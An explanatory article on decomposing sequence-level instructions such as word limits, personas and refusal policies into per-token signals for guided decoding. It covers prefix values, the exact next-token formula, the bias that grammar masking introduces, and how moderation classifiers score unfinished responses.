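# Decomposing sequence-level instructions into per-token guidance signals

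## What are sequence-level instructions and per-token signals?

A sequence-level instruction is a request about a language model's whole response, such as "use at most 100 words", "stay in character" or "refuse dangerous requests". In general, a judge needs the finished text to say whether the response complied. But a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is fixed before the later ones exist. A per-token signal is how much more or less likely a candidate for the next token becomes because of the instruction. To steer a model without retraining it, developers need to turn the instruction into such signals while the response is still being written.

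### How a language model writes

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. English tokens mostly match words, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. In their example of next-token prediction, the text begins "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, say "all", and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this time "the" has the highest probability, 0.77. A chatbot writes its answer by repeating these steps many times.

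The end-of-sequence token has a probability at every step, like any other token, but drawing it ends the response. The length of a response therefore doesn't have to be set in advance, because it results from a small chance of stopping at each of many steps. The surrounding software can also end a response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, lists separate codes for a response that finishes naturally, one that hits a token limit set by the developer, and a refusal that safety classifiers return. A token limit cuts the text off wherever it is, which is rarely what someone who asks for a short answer wants.

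The prefix is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far. A continuation is any text that completes the response from there. The base model is the model whose probabilities someone wants to adjust without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Textbooks often reserve "base model" for a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, but here the base model may have had plenty of that training. The model gives each token a probability, and the probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

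An instruction is represented here as a score on finished responses. For a hard constraint, the score is 1 or 0. *Imprompt* (2026), which presents a language for programming with prompts, treats a constraint as a yes-or-no test that a computer can run on a string of text. A graded reward is better for soft instructions such as staying in character, since one response can be more in character than another. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text generation methods, handles both kinds in the same way. It multiplies the base model's probability for each whole response by the score and aims to sample from the resulting distribution. Developers have some choice over the form of the score. "At most 100 words" is naturally a hard constraint and "keep it brief" a graded one, but a classifier's estimate of how likely a response is to be harmful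 can be used as a grade or, with a cut-off, as a yes or no.

### Three half-written responses

A response about vaccines with a 100-word limit might have used 60 words and just reached "There are three main types. The first". Counting the words shows that 40 remain and that the response has not broken the limit. Breaking it would be permanent, because no continuation removes words. But the count doesn't show how many words the model will use to describe the three types. If the 60 words had instead ended with "and that is why a booster helps.", the count would be the same, but the response would be much more likely to stay within the limit, because the end-of-sequence token might well come next.

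A persona leaves the final grade more open. Developers often set one in the system prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this is a text the software silently places before the user's message to define the model's role and tone. Suppose it asks for a lighthouse keeper in 1890, and the response so far reads "Aye, the lamp wants trimming, and when the fog comes in I". The voice fits and nothing is out of period. In the next few words, the keeper might sound the horn or check the forecast on a phone. The phone would lower the grade, though not necessarily to zero, and a strong finish could recover some of the loss.

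For the refusal policy, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a company's technical report on a classifier that reads responses as they appear, gives the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The topic is clear from this prefix, but the response could still become a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A polite refusal at the start does not settle the matter either, because the response can go on to supply the procedure, and the report labels such a response unsafe. Under its rules, a later disclaimer does not undo the harm, much as nothing written after the hundred-and-first word can bring a response back within a 100-word limit.

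### Guided decoding on three tokens

Guided decoding adjusts the base model's next-token probabilities with a per-token signal and generates text from the result. This simplified version of the lighthouse keeper example uses invented numbers and allows only three tokens after "when the fog comes in I". For each token, a scorer estimates how in character the finished response will be on average, from 0 to 1, if that token comes next.

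| Next token | Base probability | Score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| sound | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| light | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The products add up to 0.53, so the last step is to renormalise them by dividing each one by that sum, so that the probabilities total 1. "Check" goes from the most likely token to the least likely, though the program will still draw it about one time in five. Its score is low because of what the model tends to write after it, even though a lighthouse keeper might check the lamp. The program adds the drawn token to the prefix, then repeats the procedure with new probabilities and scores.

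Most versions include a setting for how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. Squaring the scores before multiplying would change the new probabilities to 0.05, 0.62 and 0.33, while raising them to the power of zero would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged. Papers often write the operation as a sum, because multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms. For instance, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adds a weighted reward to the logarithm of the base probability. Real vocabularies have far more than three tokens, so some methods score only the most probable candidates.

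A score of zero rules a token out. Programs that must produce valid code or data use this to enforce a grammar. They remove every token that would make a valid ending impossible and renormalise the rest. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that this filter guarantees a valid result but only tests whether a prefix can still be completed, ignoring how probable the valid continuations are. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) traces a distortion in the resulting text to the same omission. With the vaccine response, such a filter would do nothing for 40 words and then force the end-of-sequence token, quite possibly in mid-sentence. A more useful score would start to favour shorter explanations well before that.

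The most probable next word can be the wrong one for the same reason. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that has to find a positive ending for "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one". The most likely next word is "bad", but the sentence it leads to fails the task. Looking a few steps ahead makes "person" the better choice.

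### Other uses of a score on a prefix

Such a score can be used in training as well as in choosing the next token. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model's weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely, and the reward often arrives only once, after the last token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the resulting credit assignment problem, cites an average of about 23,000 tokens per response for DeepSeek-R1 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Some common methods give all of those tokens the same credit, although a few tokens may have decided the outcome.

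*OPPO* (2026) describes a finer ideal based on the prefix value, which is the average final score over the continuations of a prefix. A token's credit is the change in prefix value it causes. If the scores in the table are prefix values, then the value before the choice is 0.53, because the sum of the products is that average. "Sound" therefore gets a credit of 0.9 − 0.53 = +0.37, and "check" gets −0.33. Over a whole response, these credits add up to the final reward minus the value at the start.

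Moderation systems use prefix scores to decide whether to stop a response. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as it arrives, so that the surrounding software can stop the response. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) argue for forecasting whether a response will become harmful instead. After "To build a bomb, first you must", a detector of existing harm may let the response continue because no explicit violation has appeared, but the predicted risk should already be high if the likely continuations are harmful. They also warn against copying the verdict on a finished response to all its prefixes, because an unsafe verdict would then label even openings such as "I" and "The" unsafe. Either approach can make two errors that Lenin and colleagues identify. The system may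 stop a response that would have stayed safe, or it may stop one only after the user has read the harmful part.

These jobs place different requirements on the scorer. Under the multiplication in the table, only the ratios between candidates' scores matter, so doubling all three scores would change nothing after renormalising. A stopping rule compares one score with a fixed threshold, so the same doubling could halt a large share of harmless responses. Credit depends on how the score changes from one prefix to the next. A scorer can therefore rank tokens well but be unfit for deciding when to stop a response. The jobs can still overlap. Liu and colleagues chose tokens with a model trained to estimate prefix values for credit assignment, a kind of model that developers usually discard after training.

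### Prompting and best-of-N

The obvious alternative to guided decoding is to write the instruction in the prompt. This changes the text that the model conditions on, and so its next-token probabilities, but it does not change the weights or add a separate check on the result. Guided decoding adjusts the probabilities after the model has produced them. The two methods combine easily. A base model that has read "use at most 100 words" in its prompt will usually lean towards short answers already, so the per-token signal has less to correct. Anyone can write a prompt, while token-level guidance normally needs the model's next-token probabilities, which, as Welleck and colleagues note, commercial interfaces increasingly do not provide.

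A second alternative is to score the text only after it is finished. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines best-of-N as generating N independent responses to the same prompt, scoring each with a reward model and returning the highest-scoring one. This avoids having to predict how an unfinished response will turn out.

The program must generate N full responses for every one that the user sees, with diminishing returns as N grows. If the base model meets a hard constraint one time in five, five attempts give a 67 percent chance of at least one success, ten give 89 percent and twenty give 99 percent. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, even a hundred attempts give only 63 percent. The user also has to wait, because the program cannot show the first word until the last candidate is complete. When the scorer is a learned model, a large N also increases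 the risk of choosing a response that gets too high a score.

Best-of-N is still competitive, however. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments on balancing helpfulness against harm, it outperformed all other methods that leave the base model unchanged, including token-level guidance. Token-level guidance is therefore most useful when compliance is rare, responses are long, or users expect to read the response as it is generated. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate method that samples several short blocks of tokens, keeps the one with the best prefix score, and continues from there. This method matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples per step.

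### Existence, computation and approximation

Whether an instruction can be decomposed into per-token signals involves three questions. The first is whether an exact signal exists, meaning a set of next-token adjustments that would make the model write exactly as if someone had reweighted all its possible responses by a score on finished responses. The second is whether anyone can compute that signal, even if it exists. Chittepu and colleagues observe that an exact next-token rule requires a sum over all possible future tokens, which they call intractable. The third is whether an estimate that takes little compute comes close enough. The answer may well differ between a word limit, a persona and a refusal policy, and an error that hardly matters for ranking three candidate tokens may make the model stop at the wrong point.

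## Is there an exact per-token signal for every instruction?

An instruction has an exact per-token signal if a judge can score finished responses against it and the base model has some chance of complying. The signal for a token is the prefix value after the token divided by the prefix value before it. For hard constraints, this follows from Bayes' rule, and changing the weights extends it to graded rewards.

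### Hard constraints

Suppose a response can start with token A, which has a base probability of 0.6, or token B, which has 0.4. The base model complies with the instruction in 10 percent of the responses that start with A and 90 percent of those that start with B. Out of 1,000 responses, about 600 start with A, and 60 of these comply. About 400 start with B, and 360 of these comply. One in seven of the 420 compliant responses therefore starts with A. To write compliant responses in the same proportions as the base model, a guided model has to start with A with probability 1/7 and with B with probability 6/7.

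In general, let p(t | s) be the base probability of token t after prefix s, and let V(s) be the prefix value. For a hard constraint, this is the chance that the base model's finished response will comply. The exact guided probability is

q(t | s) = p(t | s) × V(s + t) / V(s)

where s + t is the prefix with the token added. For A, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.42 = 1/7. Dividing by V(s) does the renormalising, because V(s) is the sum of p(t | s) × V(s + t) over all tokens.

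Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove the formula from Bayes' rule and identify it as a case of Doob's h-transform. Doob described this transform in 1957 for random processes that are required to end in a particular set of states, and h usually denotes the probability that they would end there without that requirement. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) applies the transform to diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several rounds, so the result does not depend on writing from left to right.

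Rejection sampling can produce the same distribution by generating whole responses and discarding those that don't follow the instruction. It needs no prefix values, but in the example it takes about 2.4 attempts on average (1/0.42). Exact prefix values would reduce this to one attempt, but *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing them exactly is intractable in general.

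A grammar-style filter, which only removes tokens that make compliance impossible, would leave A at 0.6. Alpay and Senturk prove that such a filter matches the exact rule at a given prefix only if every allowed token leaves the same chance of compliance. In their example, one of two allowed tokens has a base probability of 0.4, but only 1 percent of its continuations comply, compared with 10 percent for the other. The filter leaves that token at 0.4, while the exact rule lowers it to about 0.06.

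The filter's output always complies, so the only error is in how often each compliant response appears. Suppose that in the A/B example the second token settles whether the response complies. The filter then makes every compliant response that starts with A ten times as likely as before, and every compliant response that starts with B only 1.1 times as likely. An exact signal would produce the same probabilities if the judge scored compliant A responses nine times as high as compliant B responses. Any rule for adjusting next-token probabilities is exact for some score, namely the factor by which the rule changes the probability of each finished response. An approximate signal therefore still corresponds to a definite goal, though perhaps not the one the developer intended.

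### Graded rewards

For a graded reward r, developers usually trade off a high average reward against distance from the base model. The standard measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's guided probability to its base probability, taken over responses the guided model writes. The goal is then to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model.

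The best distribution gives each finished response a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β). To see why, let Z be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses. The goal for any guided model can then be rewritten as β ln Z minus β times the model's KL divergence from this distribution. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so no other distribution does as well.

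The next-token formula stays the same, except that V(s) is now the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for any non-negative weight on finished responses, which also covers hard constraints. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses the same framework with weights from human preferences, checkers of reasoning and detectors of bad behaviour. In one application, testers steer a model towards undesirable outputs to find its weaknesses.

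In the A/B example, if a compliant response earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0, the probability of A is close to 0.6 when β is very large. It falls to 0.41 at β = 1 and 0.15 at β = 0.2, and approaches 1/7 as β goes to zero. A hard constraint is therefore the limit of a graded reward as the penalty for departing from the base model goes to zero.

The order of the operations matters, because the average of exp(r/β) is not the same as exp(r/β) for the average reward. Suppose one next token for the lighthouse keeper leads to a dull response that always gets a grade of 0.5, and another leads to a bolder response that gets 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. Both average 0.5. But with β = 0.2, the dull token has a prefix value of about 12 and the bold one about 75, so the exact rule multiplies the bold token's probability relative to the dull one's by about six. With β = 1,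 the factor is only 1.13. The bold token deserves more weight because the guided model will also choose the later tokens, and can steer towards the endings that get a 1.

Mudgal and colleagues use a simpler rule that multiplies the average reward by a strength setting and takes the exponential. It would treat the dull and bold tokens alike. Their rule is optimal for a different goal, in which the penalty applies to one token at a time and the base model finishes the response. They point out that this is more restrictive than optimising over whole responses, so the rule does not give the exact signal for the goal above.

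### When the formula applies

The exact signal is specific to a fixed base model, because prefix values are averages over what that model would write with a given prompt and sampling settings. A better model might comply 99 percent of the time after either A or B, and then the exact signal would leave both probabilities unchanged. Values measured on one model are therefore at best approximations for another.

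The instruction also has to come with a score for every finished response. A person's verdict can serve as the score, without a written rule, and if verdicts on the same text vary, the score can be the probability of a favourable one. But some instructions can't be scored this way because they apply across many responses. If a user asks a model to say "heads" in half of all conversations and "tails" in the rest, no judge can tell from one answer whether the model is complying. Responses must also end, which a token limit guarantees.

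Finally, V at the start has to be greater than zero, since the formula divides by it. It is zero for an impossible request, such as a five-word sentence that uses only three words, and no signal can help there. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so a possible request usually meets the condition in theory, but software that keeps only the most probable tokens can break it. Graded rewards always meet the condition because exp(r/β) is positive, but they need an upper limit so that the average stays finite. If the condition holds at the start, exact guidance cannot reach a dead end, because it gives zero probability to any token that makes compliance impossible.

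When several hard constraints apply at once, their separate values aren't enough to find the exact signal. Suppose half of the continuations of a prefix stay within a word limit and half stay in character. If the two halves are the same continuations, the joint value is 0.5, and if they don't overlap, it is 0. Multiplying the two values gives 0.25 in either case.

### What the signals add up to

In logarithms, the exact signal for token t is ln V(s + t) − ln V(s). When the signals are summed over a whole response, the logarithm of each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving the logarithm of the final value minus that of the starting value. In the A/B example, a compliant response starts at a value of 0.42 and ends at 1, so the total is ln(1/0.42), or about 0.87.

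| Compliant response | Signal for the first token | Signal for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A | ln(0.1/0.42) = −1.435 | ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 | 0.87 |
| Starts with B | ln(0.9/0.42) = 0.762 | ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 | 0.87 |

This cancellation also proves that choosing tokens one at a time gives the right distribution over whole responses. A total of 0.87 means the guided model is 2.4 times as likely as the base model to write any given compliant response. This factor is the same for all compliant responses, so their relative probabilities do not change. In a response that breaks the constraint, the value reaches zero at some token, and guided decoding never selects that token.

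The total is the same for A and B, but it is split very differently across the tokens. A is a poor start, so guidance makes it less likely. If the program draws A anyway, the later tokens need strong guidance, because the base model would otherwise fail nine times out of ten. If it draws B, the later tokens need almost no guidance.

With a graded reward, the total is r/β minus ln V at the start, so responses with higher rewards get higher totals. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the corresponding sum for models trained on a reward. If the training reaches the optimum, β times the sum of the log ratios of trained to original token probabilities equals the response's reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

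### Why a token has no unique contribution

There are many ways to divide the same total among the tokens, and they can all lead to the same guided model, so we can't take −1.435 as A's contribution to the result.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this freedom for an agent that receives a reward after each action. They proved that a designer can choose any function of the agent's situation, called a potential, and add its change to the reward at every step without changing which behaviour is best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) illustrate this with an agent that might go round in circles to collect bonuses. The changes in a potential add up to zero over a full circle, so the agent gains nothing by circling. A language model can't return to an earlier prefix, but the changes also cancel over a whole response if the potential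 is the same at the end of every response. Rafailov and colleagues show that the result also holds for language models with a KL penalty.

The table below divides the total for compliant responses in three ways.

| Division of the total | A | Rest after A | B | Rest after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact signals | −1.435 | 2.303 | 0.762 | 0.105 |
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0.868 | 0 | 0.868 |
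| A bonus for A, taken back later | 2 | −1.132 | 0.762 | 0.105 |

A program that used only the next token's reward would favour A in the third row. To choose correctly, it also has to count the reward the rest of the response can still bring, including the risk of failing. For A, this future value is −1.435 when the whole reward comes at the end and −3.435 when A gets the bonus. Adding the immediate reward gives −1.435 in both cases. For B, the sum is always 0.762, so all three rows give probabilities of 1/7 for A and 6/7 for B.

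A potential can also shift these sums, but only by an amount that depends on the prefix before the token. The shift is therefore the same for every candidate and renormalising removes it, so the next-token distribution is unique even though the rewards for individual tokens are not. The exact signals are the convenient choice for decoding because the future part is zero for both tokens, so the program does not have to look further ahead.

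The credits in *OPPO* are changes in prefix value, without the logarithms. They are another valid division, this time of the final score itself. A gets −0.32 and the rest of a compliant response gets +0.90, while B gets +0.48 and the rest gets +0.10. Both pairs add up to 0.58. *RED* (2024), which spreads the reward for a whole response over its tokens, also relies on such a redistribution leaving the best model unchanged.

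Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, any other kind of added reward can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a developer gives the lighthouse keeper a small bonus for every old-fashioned word and never subtracts it later. Responses crammed with "aye" and "thither" would have higher totals, and the guided model would write more of them even if the judge of the finished response found them no more in character.

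### No drift under the base model

While the base model writes on its own, the exact prefix value stays the same on average from one token to the next. In the example, it moves from 0.42 to 0.1 with probability 0.6 or to 0.9 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The property holds at every prefix because averaging over the next token and then over everything that follows is the same as averaging over all continuations at once. Zhao and colleagues state it as a one-step equation that their ideal prefix scores must satisfy.

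This property helps identify scores that cannot be prefix values. For example, the unused share of a word limit falls with every word, so it cannot be a prefix value. A prefix value already accounts for the response getting longer, and changes only when the next token makes compliance more or less likely than expected. If a learned scorer's estimates fall on average as the base model writes, they are too high for early prefixes or too low for late ones.

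It also limits how often an exact score can cause a false alarm. Suppose 1 percent of a model's responses turn out harmful, and a moderation system stops a response once its chance of harm reaches 50 percent. At least half of the stopped responses would have turned out harmful, so the system can stop at most 2 percent of all responses.

Under exact guidance, the value does tend to rise. After the first token, it is 0.1 with probability 1/7 and 0.9 with probability 6/7, for an average of 0.79. Under the base model, the logarithmic signals average −0.56 for the first token, even though the value does not change on average. Rafailov and colleagues note that such an average is always negative unless the two models are identical, so a negative average does not mean the scorer is faulty.

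### Average and best-case values

An alternative to the average over continuations is the best-case value, which is the highest score that any continuation could achieve. For a hard constraint, it is 1 if compliance is still possible and 0 otherwise, so multiplying token probabilities by it only removes tokens that make compliance impossible. A and B both have a best-case value of 1, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The best-case value does not distinguish a token that leads to compliance nine times out of ten from one that does so one time in ten.

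The best-case value works well for a different task, finding a single response with the highest score, however unlikely the base model is to write it. A program that always chooses a token with the highest best-case value will find such a response. Choosing by average value does not guarantee this. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which one opening always leads to a tiny reward, while another rarely leads to the full reward and otherwise leads to nothing. The first opening has twice the average value of the second, so a program that keeps only the prefixes with the highest averages ends up with the tiny reward. Sampling with the exact formula would earn at least a third of the full reward on average.

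Researchers disagree about which value a model should learn to predict, and with graded rewards, the values of two options can look misleadingly close. Rohatgi and colleagues also work with β ln V, which puts the prefix value back on the scale of the reward and approaches the best-case value as β goes to zero. In the A/B example with β = 0.01, β ln V is 0.977 for A and 0.999 for B. The exact rule divides this small difference by β and exponentiates the result, which multiplies the odds of B over A by nine, so a scorer that rounded both values to 1 would lose the signal.

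## Which instructions can be judged before the text ends?

A response with a 100-word limit has a prefix value of 0 from its 101st word on, whichever model is writing it. If the instruction is to mention side effects, the value reaches 1 as soon as the response mentions them. Other instructions, such as "end with a question", can't be judged until the last token. A program can often recognise when an instruction's outcome is settled without estimating probabilities, and the software that makes models write valid code or data depends on this. But a program that only checks whether a prefix can still lead to a compliant response will often give the next token the wrong probability.

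### Verdicts on an unfinished response

The field of runtime verification studies a similar problem in monitoring software that runs indefinitely, such as a server. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a monitor as a machine that reads events as they happen and returns "true", "false" or "?" after each one. Usually, "true" means every continuation meets the requirement, "false" means none does, and "?" means some do and others don't. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats "?" as a placeholder for a verdict still to come, rather than a third kind of truth. For an instruction to a language model, the corresponding verdicts are fulfilled, broken and open.

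| Instruction | Can an unfinished response break it for good? | Can an unfinished response fulfil it for good? |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with "Dear" | Yes, with any other first word | Yes, with the first word |
| Use at most 100 words | Yes, with the 101st word | No |
| Never use the word "phone" | Yes | No |
| Use at least 100 words | No | Yes, with the 100th word |
| Mention side effects | No | Yes |
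| Use exactly 100 words | Yes, with the 101st word | No |
| End with a question | No | No |
| Give a balanced summary | No | No |

Whether an instruction can be judged early depends on the judge as well as on the wording. If the judge fails any response in which the lighthouse keeper owns a phone, the response fails as soon as it gives the keeper one. If the judge goes by the overall impression, later text could still repair the persona, for instance by revealing that the phone was a dream. Under the HaloGuard rules described earlier, a response can irreversibly break a refusal policy before it ends, but it can't fulfil the policy until the end. With a graded reward, a prefix settles the grade only if every continuation would get the same one, which is rare. A prefix can still cap the grade, for instance if the judge deducts a point for each modern object.

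Judgments can also be slightly delayed, because tokens don't always end where words do. If a response has just reached "phone", the next token may turn it into "phonetics". Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) deal with the same problem in computer code in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*. More digits could turn 12 into 123, so their program treats a number as finished only after a symbol that ends it, such as a closing bracket.

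Li and colleagues' main result is that a suitable format allows more to be checked before the text ends. A compiler normally checks whether a program uses its variables correctly only after reading the whole program. They designed a version of Lua that requires code to declare each variable's type, and a parser that tracks which variables exist at each point. The parser can therefore reject a token as soon as no correct program could follow. They used it to generate rules for a video game, where no programmer would check the code before it ran. A developer could do something similar with prose by replacing "give a balanced summary" with "give two arguments for, then two against". A third argument in favour would then break the instruction immediately, though the new instruction is narrower than the original.

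### Safety and liveness

The computer scientists Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the standard definitions of two basic kinds of requirement. A safety property, such as "at most 100 words", requires that something bad never happens, and every violation shows up in some finite prefix. A liveness property, such as "at least 100 words", requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite prefix can still be extended to satisfy it.

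Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "exactly 100 words" combines "at most 100 words" and "at least 100 words." A 101st word breaks the maximum and therefore the instruction. A response that stops after 60 words meets the maximum but not the minimum, so a program that enforces an exact length also has to prevent early stopping.

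These definitions concern runs that never end, and some requirements on such runs can never be judged. Amjad and colleagues give the example that every request must eventually be acknowledged. After any finite record, the next request might go unanswered, or the system might acknowledge everything from then on, so a monitor would return "?" forever. A response does end, so a similar requirement, that it answer every question it raises, can be judged when the end-of-sequence token arrives.

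With a token limit, a prefix can break even a liveness property. For example, a response with two tokens left can no longer add a five-token phrase. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that common software for generating JSON, a data format full of nested braces, permits another opening brace as long as text of any length could close it. The response can therefore reach its limit with braces still open. Their version permits a token only if a valid ending fits into the remaining tokens. It works for rules that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine that reads the text token by token and has a fixed number of states. The program works backwards from the token limit and lists, for each number of remaining tokens, the states from which the automaton can still reach a valid ending. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct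 wrote function calls in JSON with a limit of 128 tokens, the common method produced valid output about 95 percent of the time and the new one 100 percent.

### Mixed instructions

Suppose the lighthouse keeper must answer in character in exactly three sentences, mention no modern objects, and use a period voice somewhere. This instruction has four parts, because "exactly three" sets both a minimum and a maximum. Mentioning a phone in the second sentence breaks the instruction, and so does starting a fourth sentence. The end of the third sentence satisfies the minimum, but the maximum and the ban on modern objects can still be broken until the response ends.

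Judging each part of an instruction separately can miss a failure of the whole. A single broken part always breaks the whole, but the whole can also be broken when each part could still be satisfied on its own. Suppose the keeper has written three flat sentences with no period voice. The response could still meet the sentence count by stopping now, or acquire a period voice by adding a fourth sentence, but it can't do both.

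A similar problem arises with "or". At the start of a response, "use fewer than 100 words" and "use at least 100 words" are both open, but the instruction to do one or the other is already fulfilled. "Mention the lamp or mention the fog" also joins two open parts, but it is still open. So the verdicts on the parts don't determine the verdict on the whole, as Amjad and colleagues explain with an equivalent example from logic. They first combine the sets of texts that satisfy each part, then check what the prefix settles. Exact prefix values for the parts don't determine the value for the whole either.

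### Masking in grammar-constrained decoding

The grammar filter from the earlier sections turns these verdicts into token probabilities, a method called grammar-constrained decoding. Removing the tokens with a "broken" verdict is called masking. Li and colleagues note that commercial and open-source tools use it widely because it is simple.

However, an open verdict covers every chance of compliance between 0 and 1. In the example from the previous section, tokens A and B are both open, so masking leaves A at 0.6, although the exact probability is 1/7. Runtime verification has a related difficulty with requirements that stay open indefinitely. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the uninformative "?" verdict with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score.

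Work on this distortion in language models goes back to *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al., 2024), which introduced "expected future grammaticality". *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) defines this as the probability that a continuation sampled from the model will produce a valid text. This is the prefix value for the constraint "follow the grammar".

*The Parser Already Knows* adapts a small example from another paper. A model writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. Preserving the model's preferences among valid strings means giving each of these 17 strings a probability of 1/17.

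Masking permits both digits at the first step because each can lead to a valid string. The first digit is therefore 0 half of the time, and after a 0, masking permits only more zeros. So 00000 comes up half of the time, which is 8.5 times as often as it should. Each of the other 16 strings comes up 1/32 of the time, about half as often as it should.

The prefix values correct this in one step. After a first 0, the unmasked model would write four more zeros with probability 1/16. After a first 1, it would always produce a valid string. Multiplying these values by the base probability of 1/2 gives 1/32 and 1/2, which renormalise to 1/17 and 16/17. The later digits need no correction, because both digits are equally safe after a first 1 and only one is allowed after a first 0.

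The error also grows with the length of the text. If the strings had 20 digits and the same rule applied, masking would still produce the all-zero string half the time, although its correct probability would be 1 in 524,289.

### When is masking harmless?

Masking is exact at a given step when every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a compliant text. This condition comes from Alpay and Senturk's proof, and Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) also derive it in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. The chance can be tiny, because renormalisation cancels any factor shared by all permitted tokens.

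Alpay and Senturk prove that when the chances differ, the KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the exact ones at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest chance to the lowest. For A and B, this limit is ln 9, or about 2.2, and the actual divergence is 0.56.

Masking is exact for the whole response only if the condition holds at every step where masking affects the choice of token. The condition nearly holds when the model would almost always comply anyway, as when a capable model is clearly told to write JSON. Banning a rare word should also be fairly harmless if the candidates for the next token are about equally likely to lead to it. Length limits are worse, because some tokens start long explanations and others finish them.

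Nie and colleagues ran a test that resembles a length limit. A random process writes 30 binary digits, each with a 0.7 probability of being 1, and the limit is 15 ones. Masking changes nothing until the process has written 15 ones, usually around the 21st digit, and then forces every remaining digit to be 0. The exact rule lowers the probability of a 1 to 0.482 at the first digit and spreads the ones evenly over the string. Masking would likewise leave the vaccine response unchanged until it reached its 100-word limit, and then force it to end.

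They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In this test it was 0.909.

### How large is the distortion in language models?

Nie and colleagues also measured this distortion with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. For JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid texts, the distance between the masked and exact distributions ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets with up to 16 characters, it was 0.996. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, makes generation faster but reproduces the distortion.

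The figure for brackets needs careful reading, though, because the distance measures how faithfully a method keeps the base model's relative probabilities among compliant texts, which may favor poor texts. Qwen3-8B almost never writes a balanced string of brackets without a mask. In a follow-up run, nearly all of the exact distribution's probability was on ending the response at once, since an empty string counts as balanced. Someone who asked for brackets would probably prefer the masked output. A developer who doesn't want empty responses has to rule them out in the constraint.

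### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which uses past failures to correct the probabilities. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the program samples a text. If the text is invalid, the program records it, removes its probability from the choices that led there, and samples again. The probabilities approach the exact ones as the record grows. This works well if a few invalid texts account for most failures, but a long text can go wrong in exponentially many ways. ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*.

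Looking one token ahead takes much less computation. For each candidate, Nie and colleagues added up the probabilities of the valid tokens that could follow it, using the current step's probabilities as a stand-in for the next step's. When a toy language model wrote brackets, this reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.359. But it increased the distance for three of four JSON formats, where a single token can completely change what may follow. Sampling eight continuations for every candidate reduced the distance for brackets to 0.018, but required about 86 extra model runs per token.

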